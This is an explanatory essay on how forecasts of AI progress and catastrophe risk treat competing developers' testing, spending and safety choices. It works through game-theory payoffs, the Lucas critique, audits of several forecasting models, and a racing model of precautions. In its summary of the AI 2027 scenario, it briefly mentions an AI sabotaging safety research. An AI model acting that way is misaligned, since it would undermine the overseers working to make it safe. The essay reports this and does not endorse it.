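# Strategic responses of competing AI developers in forecasts of AI progress and risk

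## Fixed trends, strategic responses and the ideas needed to compare them

A forecast of AI progress and risk is an estimate of when AI systems will reach some level of ability and how likely they are to do serious harm along the way. It depends partly on technical trends, such as the growth of computing power, and partly on what developers do. Developers are organisations, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that build frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time. They decide how much to spend, how long to test a model and when to release it. Forecasters have to put numbers on those decisions, and the easiest numbers to use come from past behaviour. If a developer tested each of its last few models for two months, the forecaster assumes two months for the next.

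Suppose a rival that was until recently a year behind this developer catches up next year. The record may not show whether the developer will still test as long, spend as much and release as late as the trend implies, because it made all those choices with a comfortable lead. The economist Robert Lucas raised a similar problem about economic policy in 1976. People's past behaviour was partly a reaction to the policy of the day, so a forecaster can't assume they will behave the same way under a new policy.

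### Inputs, responses and equilibrium

A *fixed input*, which economists call exogenous, is a quantity that the forecaster sets in advance and that nothing inside the model can change. It can vary over time, as when testing time shrinks by a week every year. It can also be uncertain. In a *Monte Carlo forecast*, the forecaster runs the model many times, draws the uncertain inputs at random for each run, and reads the answer from the spread of results. Testing time is still a fixed input if the forecaster draws it ten thousand times from a range of one to three months without taking account of how close the rival is.

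A *single-actor forecast* follows one developer, or the whole industry as if it were one, without modelling rivals' choices. This is a reasonable starting point, and the economist Gan (2026) uses it in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelling a single frontier before adding rivals. In the paper's illustrative numbers, three developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts in every field if they race, and 69 months if they follow a common rule on how much computing power goes into research.

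*Hazard* is the rate per unit of time at which a catastrophe occurs, given that none has occurred yet. Gan gives a handy conversion: a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year adds up to 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. If developers cut their testing and the hazard doubled to 2 percent a month, the year's probability would be about 21 percent. Take a forecaster who thinks a rival has even odds of catching up at the start of the year, and who knows that testing would then stop. That forecaster should report about 16 percent. One who holds testing fixed reports 11, however carefully the other inputs were chosen. (The doubling is an assumption, there only to show how an error about conduct turns into an error about risk.)

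A *strategic response* is a change in one developer's choice caused by what a rival has done or what the developer expects it to do. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said that a security breach involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, forced OpenAI to pause its model training. By his account, the pause was not a strategic response, because the breach caused it rather than a competitor's move. The laboratory experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides clearer cases, because players based their choices on their opponent's previous behaviour and their own place in the race.

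To include such responses in a forecast, the forecaster replaces a number with a *response rule*, which states what a developer will choose for each choice or position of its rivals. For example, a developer might test for two months if its nearest rival is more than six months behind, and for one month otherwise. Once every developer has a rule, the forecaster looks for a set of choices that satisfies all the rules at once. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two friends who like different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, because whoever left would drink alone. An equilibrium is stable only in this narrow sense, and may still be bad for every player.

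### Two developers and another month of testing

Two developers each have a finished model. Each can test it for another month or release it now, and must decide without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs below cover everything each developer cares about, including revenue, reputation and its own share of any harm. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the developer choosing the row.

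| | Rival tests | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer tests** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Developer releases** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the rival tests, the developer gets 3 by testing and 4 by releasing. If the rival releases, it gets 1 by testing and 2 by releasing. Its response rule is therefore to release whatever the rival does, and the rival's rule is the same. Both release and get 2 each. No other outcome is an equilibrium, because a developer that is testing always gains by switching to release. The game is a prisoner's dilemma because both developers would get 3 if they both tested.

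Before the rival appeared, the same developer had no one to lose customers to. If a tested model was worth 3 to it and an untested one 2, it spent an extra month testing every model it built. A forecaster who studied that record would predict an extra month of testing for next year. But once the rival arrived with a comparable model, the developer did no extra testing, even though its attitude to safety had not changed. A longer record would not have helped the forecaster, because even a hundred models from before the rival arrived would all show the same extra month.

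*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) makes the argument in general terms. A company that is certain to be first will invest in safety as far as customers, liability law and regulators make it worthwhile. If it has rivals, it gains more from speed, so it invests less in safety. Working out how much less requires a fuller model, such as the one in *Racing to the precipice* (2013) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman.

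So far, only the order of the payoffs matters. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) includes the same caveat about its own payoff tables. If the 4 were replaced with 40, both developers would still release.

### When restraint is an equilibrium too

The lone releaser's payoff might be 2.5 instead of 4, with the other payoffs unchanged. A regulator could fine the developer, for example, or customers could sue. Being first may also be worth less than people in the industry suppose. Askell and colleagues point out that a late entrant can free-ride on the leader's research and knows more about the market by the time it enters.

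If the rival tests, the developer now gets 3 by testing and 2.5 by releasing, so it tests. If the rival releases, the developer still gets 1 by testing and 2 by releasing, so it releases. Its response rule is now to do what the rival does. It is an equilibrium for both to test, and also for both to release. The rule changes when the payoff from releasing while the rival tests falls to 3, because releasing is then no better than testing.

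Game theorists call this a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. Brian Skyrms, in the book *The Stag Hunt*, locates the difference from the prisoner's dilemma in beliefs: what is rational for one player depends on what that player thinks the other will do. Askell and colleagues' condition for cooperating puts a number on it. Let p be the probability the developer gives to the rival testing. Testing is better when

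3p + 1(1 − p) > 2.5p + 2(1 − p),

which works out to p > 2/3. A developer that is 60 percent sure of its rival's restraint expects 2.2 from testing and 2.3 from releasing. It releases, although both would be better off if it didn't. (When each developer tests with probability exactly 2/3, neither gains by changing, which makes a third equilibrium, but a slight shift in confidence tips it over.) Here the size of the payoffs does matter. If the lone releaser got only 2, a little over 50 percent confidence would be enough.

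The payoff to a developer that tests while the other releases matters as much. If each developer gets 3 when both test and 2 when both release, there are four cases.

| | The one who waits gets less than 2 | The one who waits gets more than 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Lone releaser gets more than 3** | Both release | One tests, the other releases |
| **Lone releaser gets less than 3** | Both test, or both release | Both test |

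So rivalry can lead to restraint, and sometimes restraint is the only possible outcome. More detailed models show much the same range of outcomes. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two developers who continuously choose their speed while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Once capabilities outrun safety, a disaster that would end both developers' profits becomes possible. Among strategies that depend only on the current state of the race, the only equilibrium when the risk is low is racing, with both developers going as fast as they can. When the risk is high, the only equilibrium is pacing, with both going slower than they could so that safety can keep up. In between, both are equilibria. Roussel and colleagues, whose players are two states, also find a lopsided case, in which the leader pauses out of caution while the laggard races because it sees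 a chance to overtake.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) shows most clearly what determines whether competitors face a prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one. The first to build AI that can stand in for human thinking on most tasks gets a prize of A, and the other gets B. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance x, below one half, of being first. If either accelerates, both bear a cost c. Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B). With illustrative values of A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, that gain is 2. If c is 1, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 3, mutual restraint is an equilibrium, and the problem is one of trust.

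Mutual acceleration is an equilibrium in that model however large c becomes, because the model assumes that one accelerating country is enough to impose the full cost on both. The second country therefore adds no danger by accelerating too. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among the things a later model might change. A forecaster who applies the game to developers should examine the assumption carefully, because racing may no longer be an equilibrium if a second reckless developer adds risk.

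Much of the public argument over whether an AI race is inevitable depends on these payoffs. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence between states is a trust dilemma, because war or loss of control would be so bad for the winner too. This may be true of states but not of companies. A company's losses are limited to its own ruin, and harm to others affects its payoff only to the extent that its managers care or the law makes it pay. Fudenberg and Koh assume that developers maximise profit and that disaster costs them only lost profit. They note that restraint would be easier to sustain if developers also counted some of society's losses.

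### Which equilibrium, and which choice

When there are two equilibria, the forecaster can't tell from the payoffs alone which one will happen, but the order of moves can help. Suppose one developer decides first and its rival can see the decision. If the payoff for releasing while the other developer tests is 2.5, the first developer tests, the rival does the same, and both get 3. If that payoff is 4, the first developer releases because it foresees that its rival would respond to testing by releasing.

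Even in the prisoner's dilemma, developers can sustain restraint if the game repeats. Suppose the two developers face the original choice every month, and each tests until the other releases early, then releases early every month after that. A developer that breaks this pattern gets 4 that month and 2 every month after, instead of 3 every month. It keeps testing if it values a payoff next month at more than half the same payoff this month. Abraham and colleagues analyse a threat of this kind but caution that the game ends when the technology arrives. The threat weakens as the last round seems closer, which is when testing matters most. Verification doesn't guarantee restraint either. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) solves a two-country game in which monitoring can sustain a pause if it costs neither side more than that side gains, but mutual racing is still an equilibrium.

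A forecast therefore needs to include both outcomes, give each a probability, and explain where the probabilities came from. Averaging the outcomes first is a mistake. For example, a forecast of two weeks' testing would be wrong if the developers will either both test for a month or both release immediately.

"Test for another month" also combines three choices that rivals can affect separately. *Precautions* are the testing, safeguards and safety research that make a model less dangerous. *Speed of development* is how fast the developer makes its models more capable, and *timing of release* is when a finished model reaches customers. A developer can change one without changing the others. *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) reports remarks in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company held its Mythos model back for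 four months. That was a decision about release, and a forecaster can't infer from it alone how fast research continued inside the company. The gap between development and release can also affect the race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing is harder to sustain when developers can hide new capabilities until deployment, because a developer can build a larger lead before its rival is able to react.

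## Finding where a forecast holds developers' behaviour fixed

Few forecasts list what they assume about developers. The assumptions are built into the growth rate of a spending series, a constant that splits computing power between uses, or a condition attached to the headline date. The forecaster can find them by going through the documentation and listing every input that represents someone's decision.

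| Input | What a rival's move might do to it |
|---|---|
| Growth of computing power | A developer borrows to match a rival's new data centres |
| Research share (the fraction of computing power spent on making models more capable) | A developer that is falling behind moves chips from customers to research |
| Safety share (the fraction spent on making models safer) | The same developer takes chips from safety work too |
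| Staffing | Rivals bid for the same researchers |
| Release delay | A developer launches early to get in ahead of a rival |
| Publication | A developer stops publishing what a rival could copy |
| Willingness to pause | A developer stops while it has a long lead, and won't once the lead is gone |

A forecaster who expects ideas to spread between developers as fast as they used to is holding fixed developers' decisions about what to publish, which are easy to overlook. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the main conclusions of METR, which evaluates AI models, but omits most of the most informative evidence behind them. Anthropic redacted that evidence on the grounds that it could speed up other developers.

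For each input, the forecaster then asks whether it would change if a rival's position changed. It helps to test a specific case, such as moving the nearest rival from twelve months behind to one month behind, holding everything else fixed, and following the change through the equations. Often the equations have no variable for the rival, so nothing changes, and the forecaster has to judge whether something should have.

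Each input gets one of four marks. It is *fixed* if nothing inside the model can change it. It is *optimised for one decision-maker* if the model sets it to the best value for a single developer or for the economy as a whole. It is *written in by hand* if the forecaster scripted its changes, either in a story or as a schedule. It is *solved as a game* if the model calculates it from several developers' response rules together. Inputs in the same model can get different marks. An input can respond to many things, such as economic growth, without responding to rivals.

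Finally, the forecaster changes each doubtful input by as much as a rival plausibly could and reruns the model. If the forecast barely changes, the input can stay fixed.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario AI 2027, published the AI Futures Model in December 2025. The model forecasts when the leading developer will have an *Automated Coder*, meaning AI that the developer would keep over its human programmers if it had to choose, and how long the later steps to superintelligence will take. In the model, computing power and research effort make AI more capable, and more capable AI does more of the research. Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

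The modellers supply the leading developer's computing power and human staff as fixed time series. The percentages of computing power used for training, experiments and automated coders are also constant, and none is set aside for safety work. The model does optimise coding labour, dividing it between people and AI in the most productive way, but it does so for a single decision-maker. No rival appears in the equations, so the forecast is the same whether the nearest competitor is a year behind or a month behind.

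A reader asked why the model didn't also allocate computing power optimally. One of the modellers replied that they had expected this to matter less than other things, and that it was hard to say what "optimal" meant. If the aim is to have the best possible AI model at the end of the year, the developer should use all its computing power for experiments until a certain day, then switch it all to training. But that requires a deadline, which seemed unnatural in the model. Deadlines are more natural in a race, because a developer can work towards the date when it expects its rival to arrive.

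The two outside series matter a good deal. With median settings, the group's previous model, from April 2025, gave January 2027 as the date for AI that could replace a developer's best programmers, and the new one gave December 2031. The modellers attribute about one year of the difference to slower projected growth in computing power and staff, two to a smaller boost to research from AI before it fully automates coding, one to adding computing power for experiments, and one to changes in other parameters. None of these changes concerned rivals, but a rival that provoked a similar change in spending and hiring would also move the date by about a year.

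The group's 2026 updates changed the forecast dates but left these marks in place. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In the August update, Brendan Halstead expected more spending on AI than before but noted that the input series had not changed since December. Drawing on its work on AI 2040: Plan A, the group also made the model simulate the leading developer's training runs in that update. Users can now estimate the effect of a policy that cuts computing power.

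It also clarified what the forecasts assume about pausing. The documentation had implied that they allowed for deliberate slowdowns, but some of the forecasters were assuming there would be none. Since August the forecasts have been conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible, which fixes willingness to pause at zero, as the group acknowledges.

A forecast can reasonably assume that developers won't deliberately slow down, but a reader has to remember the condition. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Suppose a reader starts from 50 percent and sees a 30 percent chance of a slowdown long enough to push the date past 2027. If the reader thinks a slowdown is equally likely whether progress is fast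 or slow, the chance of arrival before 2028 falls to 35 percent. But developers are more likely to slow down if progress alarms them. Suppose instead that the chance of a slowdown is 50 percent if the AI would otherwise have arrived before 2028, and 10 percent if it wouldn't. With the two cases equally likely, the overall chance of a slowdown is still 30 percent, but the chance of arrival before 2028 is now 25 percent.

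Some assumptions about developers' decisions are harder to spot because they look like measurements. The August update added the leading developer's revenue as one way to judge how close an Automated Coder is. The group fitted revenue to a capability index and found that it had grown tenfold for every 15 points, which is about a year's progress at the current rate. If a price war halved what the leader earns at any given level of capability, AI would have to gain another 4.5 points before revenue reached the level the forecaster was waiting for. The forecast date would slip by nearly four months, even though AI had become no less capable. The group acknowledges that the fit leaves out profit margins and the share of computing power that goes to customers, and rivals can affect both.

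### Davidson's takeoff model and GATE

Tom Davidson built a takeoff model for the foundation Open Philanthropy. It starts from the computing power needed to train AI that can do any cognitive task, then tracks progress towards it from better chips, better algorithms and bigger budgets. Ajeya Cotra's earlier report, Bio Anchors, assumed that algorithms improve at a steady rate. In Davidson's model, progress in algorithms and hardware depends on research spending, and spending accelerates as full automation gets closer.

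Spending in this model rises because AI is getting better, but it follows a schedule that Davidson supplied and would rise in the same way with one developer or ten. Davidson discusses some strategic choices, such as a developer keeping its best AI for its own research instead of selling it, or people slowing down once they grow worried. These choices inform Davidson's probabilities, but the model doesn't solve for them.

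The economic model in *GATE* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, goes a step further by using optimisation to calculate the path of investment. AI automates work, the economy grows, and part of the proceeds pays for more chips and research, with extra costs for expanding too fast. Epoch AI warns that a strange result may only mean the optimiser has gone wrong, and suggests changing the parameters slightly to check.

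Investment in GATE is best marked as optimised for one decision-maker. GATE's investor acts for the whole economy, so it would never build a data centre just to stop a rival from winning customers. Epoch offers add-ons for investors' uncertainty and for research that benefits people other than those who paid for it. Both make the investment more realistic, but neither makes one developer react to another. It isn't obvious whether GATE overestimates or underestimates investment as a result, because real developers may spend too little on research that others can copy and too much on trying to be first.

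### METR's trend line

METR measures a model by its *time horizon*: the length of task, timed on skilled humans, that the model completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used 170 tasks and fitted a straight line:

log(time horizon) = α + β × release date.

The horizon doubled about every 207 days, from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. If the trend continues, AI will manage tasks that take a person a working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. METR has since revised its set of tasks, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the new doubling times as 196 days for 2019–2025 and 131 days since 2023.

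The extrapolation's only input is the date, and it holds β fixed, although every decision in the audit table affects β in some way. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, show what follows if just one of those decisions changes. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Algorithms improve through experiments, which also need computing power, and each improvement may be harder to find than the last. If computing power for experiments grows at a constant rate, algorithms eventually improve at a constant rate proportional to it. The growth rates of training compute, algorithms and the horizon are then all proportional to the growth rate of total computing power, so halving that rate also halves the growth rate of the horizon.

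Whitfill and colleagues then use OpenAI's own projection of its spending, which slows from about 2028. This moves the forecast date for AI completing month-long tasks at 50 percent reliability from 2029 to 2033. At 80 percent reliability the delay is seven years, because that milestone was already further off and more of the progress towards it has to happen after spending slows.

They checked the theory on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but use the same algorithms. The relation between computing power and time horizon was close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, with some levelling off at the top. They don't consider this decisive. The bigger worry is that in their main model only computing power drives algorithmic progress, so AI that does research can't speed it up. Lifland and colleagues report METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic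 is running at about twice its historical rate, and that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. If so, a cut in computing power would probably slow progress by less than the simple rule implies. The cut would still change β, and developers take each other into account when they decide how much computing power to buy.

### The AI 2027 scenario

AI 2027, published in April 2025, contains many strategic responses. China steals the model weights of the leading American developer, called OpenBrain, and is then only a few months behind. Signs appear that OpenBrain's AI is sabotaging safety research. A committee of officials and people from the company votes on whether to slow down, and the scenario has one ending for each result. The authors thought the ending in which OpenBrain keeps racing was more likely.

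In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, explains how its numerical forecasts relate to its story. The forecast of computing power was finished early and used almost directly in the story. The forecasts of timelines and takeoff came later, when shifting the events by a year would have taken a lot of rewriting. They influenced the spacing of some milestones but mainly set out the authors' reasoning. None of these forecasts generates the committee's vote, so a reader can pick the ending but can't use the numbers to find out how the committee would have voted if China had been a year behind.

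Forecasters can still learn something by writing a response in by hand. The authors tried for a while to write a good ending in which developers needed longer than two or three months to make their AI safe. They gave up because they couldn't make the necessary geopolitics believable, a problem they wouldn't have found through any of the supplementary forecasts.

| Model | Computing power or spending | Responses to rivals |
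|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model | Fixed | None |
| Davidson's takeoff model | Written in by hand, rising as AI improves | None |
| GATE | Optimised for one decision-maker | None |
| METR's trend line | Fixed, as part of the slope | Only those already in the data |
| AI 2027 | Fixed, from a separate forecast | Written in by hand |

None of the five solves developers' choices as a game.

### The Lucas critique

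Lucas's 1976 paper, *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique*, explains why holding behaviour fixed can matter even when a trend fits the past very well. Economists of the time judged a policy by fitting equations to old data, changing the policy variable and calculating the result. One relation they relied on, the Phillips curve, linked higher inflation to lower unemployment. It held only under the old policy, while people expected prices to be fairly stable. As inflation rose, workers and businesses came to expect it and built it into wages and prices, and in the 1970s inflation and unemployment rose together.

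Suppose a developer delays each release by half a month, plus a quarter of a month for every month of its lead. For several years its lead stays between five and seven months, so its delays stay between 1.75 and 2.25 months. A forecaster who fits a trend to these delays will predict a delay of two months, with a narrow margin of error. If a rival then cuts the lead to one month, the delay will drop to 0.75 months.

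A better forecaster might notice that the delay depends on the lead and correctly predict 0.75. But the critique also applies to that rule, because the quarter of a month reflects what the developer stands to gain by being first and to lose through a bad release. If being first becomes worth twice as much, the quarter of a month will change, and the forecaster can't work out the new figure from the old data. A response rule fitted to past behaviour can therefore predict the effect of a change in the lead, but little else. To predict the effect of a change in the prize or the law, the forecaster has to model what the developer wants and derive the rule again.

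### The case for leaving trends alone

AI developers were competing throughout the years when METR's time horizons were doubling, so the slope of that trend already includes the effect of competition. A forecaster who starts from that slope and then speeds it up "because there is a race" counts that effect twice.

Forecasts that assume fixed trends have also been accurate about some inputs that developers control. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that Cotra and Davidson came close on how much developers would be willing to spend and on the price of computing power, so they more or less predicted the boom in data centres. Their big mistake was to forecast that algorithms would become 30 percent more efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 200 percent. Over five years, the actual rate compounds to a factor of 243, compared with less than 4 at the forecast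 rate. They got spending right without a theory of how developers react to rivals, and such a theory probably wouldn't have fixed their estimate for algorithms.

Forecasts of strategic behaviour can also be wrong. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to 75 percent. That is a decent result for such a specific forecast. AI 2027 also predicted that by mid-2026 the Chinese government would be merging the country's AI projects and giving priority to computing power. In August, the AI Futures Project judged that this prediction was probably wrong, since it would most likely have heard about such a change. The scenario was more accurate about how far China trailed, putting it about six months behind, compared with the group's later estimate of about seven.

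METR's trend is also more robust than critics sometimes suppose. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to account for failed human attempts and uncertainty about how long tasks take people. The horizons shifted a lot, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. When the trend has been wrong recently, it has underestimated progress. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, calculated in January that the long-run trend implied a horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of the year, and guessed 24 instead. By early March, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, though with a range from 5 to 66. The obvious correction is to use the faster recent trend, but that still extrapolates from past progress. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model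 capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

More elaborate models can also be wrong. In August, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Model gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. Lifland and colleagues infer a 1.7-fold speed-up from METR's estimate for Anthropic. The model was wrong mainly about how quickly AI would become useful for research, and adding rules for how rivals respond would not have prevented that error.

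Every added rule also needs numbers that someone has to estimate, so modelling a response improves a forecast when the response is larger than the error in estimating it. Suppose a forecast assumes eight weeks of testing, but rivalry cuts it to six. The forecast is wrong by two weeks. A race model that is right on average but typically misses by three weeks does worse, even though it is more realistic. If rivalry instead cuts testing to two weeks, the fixed forecast is wrong by six weeks, and the race model, still typically wrong by three, is more accurate.

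### When a past trend stops being a guide

The argument that past data already contain competition is sound as long as the competition stays much the same, but it may fail if the number of rivals changes. Data on half a dozen developers spending heavily for fear of each other are a poor guide to what two would spend after the others had merged or run out of money.

The gap between rivals can change even faster. If the best Chinese models are seven months behind, a theft of model weights like the one in AI 2027 could close most of that gap almost at once.

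The benefit of being first is probably changing. When two developers improve at the same speed, a six-month lead stays six months. If AI lets the leader go twice as fast while the follower keeps to the old pace, that lead grows in a year to 18 months of progress at the old pace. It isn't clear that any developer will pull away like this, since its rivals have AI too. But a developer that believes this could happen has more reason than it had in 2022 to compete for a small lead and to keep its methods secret.

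Perceived danger matters because it can reverse how developers respond to a rival. Lifland and colleagues argue for an industry-wide pause because, they say, developers are not on track to make the next generation of AI researchers safe. If developers come to agree, a closer rival might make them more willing to negotiate rather than more likely to hurry. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, developers switch in this way, from racing to pacing, once the risk is high enough. A trend fitted to years when developers thought the risk was low would not predict that switch.

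A change in the rules is the case closest to Lucas's own. Suppose a government cuts every developer's computing power by 30 percent, and each had been using half of it for research. If that share stays fixed, computing power for research also falls by 30 percent. But developers that still want to beat each other may move chips from serving customers to research. If they raise the research share to 65 percent, research keeps 45.5 of every 50 units it had, a cut of only 9 percent. Anyone who judges such a policy using a model with constant shares should at least run it again with a higher research share. Otherwise the policy will look more effective than it is.

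## Modelling how safety precautions respond to rivals

A payoff table can show that a developer will test less once it has a rival, but a forecaster also needs to know how much less, and what happens when a third developer arrives. *Racing to the precipice* quantifies both effects with a model, and most of the algebra is short enough to do by hand.

### One race and one choice of safety

In the model, n developers race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a *capability*, c, which is how fast it would go with no precautions. Capabilities are independent, and every value from 0 to µ is equally likely. Each developer then chooses its *safety*, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's own safety.

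A developer values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is *enmity*. At e = 0, the developer doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

The scores have no natural unit, but they can be measured in months. Suppose complete safety would delay a developer by eight months, and that without precautions the fastest possible developer would finish 12 months before the slowest. Then µ is 12/8, or 1.5. The examples below use this value unless stated otherwise. Skimping on safety rarely changes who wins when µ is large, because developers differ so much in ability. When µ is close to 0, skimping decides who wins, and in equilibrium nobody takes any precautions.

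Enmity sounds like an attitude, but it is a ratio of stakes:

e = (own success − rival's success) / (own success − disaster).

A developer that values its own success at 100, a rival's at 40 and a disaster at −20 has an enmity of 0.5, because it loses half as much from a rival's success (60) as from a disaster (120). If a company cares only about avoiding bankruptcy, and coming second would bankrupt it as surely as a disaster would, its enmity is 1, even if the people running it are on excellent terms with their rivals.

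### Nobody knows any capability

If no developer knows even its own capability, they are all in the same position. In the symmetric equilibrium they choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n.

Suppose one of them cuts its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth (1 − e)s, a difference of es, so the cut gains it esε/µ. But if it does win, its AI is now more likely to fail, which costs it ε/n on average. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

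es/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en), capped at 1.

With two developers and e = 1, s is 0.75 and the risk of disaster is 25 percent. If one developer cuts its safety by 0.03, its chance of winning rises by two percentage points, which multiplied by 0.75 is a gain of 0.015. The loss is half of 0.03, also 0.015, so the developer has no reason to make the cut. With a third developer, the same cut still gains 0.015 but loses only 0.01, because each developer wins a third of the time instead of half. All three therefore cut their safety until s reaches 0.5.

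In this model, safety falls when a third developer joins the race because each developer will then probably lose, and precautions on a losing AI are wasted. The gain from a small cut in precautions is the same with three developers as with two, so the fall is not caused by developers becoming more desperate to win.

### Each developer knows its own capability

Now a developer can choose its safety according to its capability, x. Suppose that more capable developers take more precautions but still end up with higher scores, so that the most capable one always wins. The same balancing of gain and cost gives

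e(n − 1)s = x(1 − s′),

where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. A straight line through zero satisfies this equation, and the result is s = x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1.

With two developers and e = 1, each sets its safety at half its capability, so a developer with a capability of 1.2 chooses a safety of 0.6. The more capable one has an average capability of 1, so the winner's average safety is 0.5 and the risk is 50 percent. With five developers, each sets its safety at a fifth of its capability. The most capable one has an average capability of 1.25, so the winner's average safety is 0.25 and the risk is 75 percent.

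### All capabilities are public

If everyone knows everything, only the gap Δ between the leader and the runner-up matters. The runner-up can win by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety. Winning this way is worth s − Δ to the runner-up, while losing is worth (1 − e)s, so it has no reason to overtake as long as s is no more than Δ/e. The leader therefore sets its safety at Δ/e, or at 1 if Δ is larger than e.

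In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) give the runner-up's level of safety in equilibrium. It is (1 − e)Δ/e as long as the leader's safety is below 1, which makes the two developers' scores equal. If the leader took any more precautions, it would lose.

Suppose the leader is three months ahead and complete safety would take eight months. If e = 1, the leader spends three months on safety, which is its entire lead, and the runner-up spends none. The risk is 5/8, or about 63 percent. If e = 0.5, the leader spends six months, the runner-up spends three, and the risk is 25 percent.

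Averaging over all possible gaps gives the last row of the table below, which shows the probability of disaster when µ = 1.5.

| | Two developers, e = 1 | Five developers, e = 1 | Two developers, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody knows any capability** | 25% | 70% | 0% |
| **Each knows its own** | 50% | 75% | 33% |
| **All are public** | 52% | 75% | 30% |

*Racing to the precipice* states in its abstract that the danger increases the more developers know about each other. The last column is an exception, and the paper acknowledges that public information can be safer than private information when enmity is low. Ignorance of all capabilities is never worse than either.

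When developers know only their own capabilities, the winner is reckless only if its capability is low, which means every developer in the race must be weak. When all capabilities are public, the winner can be reckless whenever the top two are close in capability. If capabilities vary widely, a small gap between the top two is much more common than a field of weak developers. With two developers, e = 1 and µ = 5, the risk is 5 percent if capabilities are private and 19 percent if they are public.

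By the same reasoning, extra rivals can reduce the risk. If µ = 5, e = 0.5 and capabilities are private, the risk is 3 percent with two developers and about 1 percent with five, because five developers are less likely than two to all be weak.

### A third developer enters

Suppose a forecaster correctly measures safety at 0.75 for two developers who have e = 1 and no knowledge of capabilities. A third developer then enters. If the forecaster assumes that safety stays at 0.75, they will predict a 25 percent risk of disaster, but the model gives 50 percent. A fourth developer would raise the model's figure to about 63 percent.

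A forecaster who fits a response rule can do worse. If two developers know their own capabilities, each sets its safety at half its capability, and a forecaster with plenty of data could confirm this. The forecaster then applies the same rule to three developers. The best of three is more capable on average than the best of two, so the forecast risk falls from 50 percent to 44 percent. But with three developers, each sets its safety at only a third of its capability, and the risk actually rises to about 63 percent. This is another case of the Lucas critique, and here the forecast gets the direction of the change wrong.

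When capabilities are public, the leader's safety is Δ/e however many developers there are. A forecaster who has measured how precautions depend on the lead therefore only needs to work out how a third developer changes the lead. The average lead shrinks from 0.5 to 0.375, and the forecaster correctly predicts that the risk will rise from 52 percent to 63 percent.

In 2013, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman thought AI research was close to the case of complete ignorance, because organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers can now test each other's released models, so the public-information case is probably a better starting point, at least for models already on sale.

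### Whose enmity matters, and what can change it

The model gives every developer the same enmity. If enmity differs between developers and capabilities are public, the e in Δ/e is the runner-up's, because the leader's safety depends on whether the runner-up would find it worthwhile to overtake. Even a leader that would be perfectly happy to see its rival succeed spends only three months on safety if that rival is three months behind with e = 1. To predict the leader's precautions, a forecaster therefore needs to estimate the runner-up's enmity rather than the leader's.

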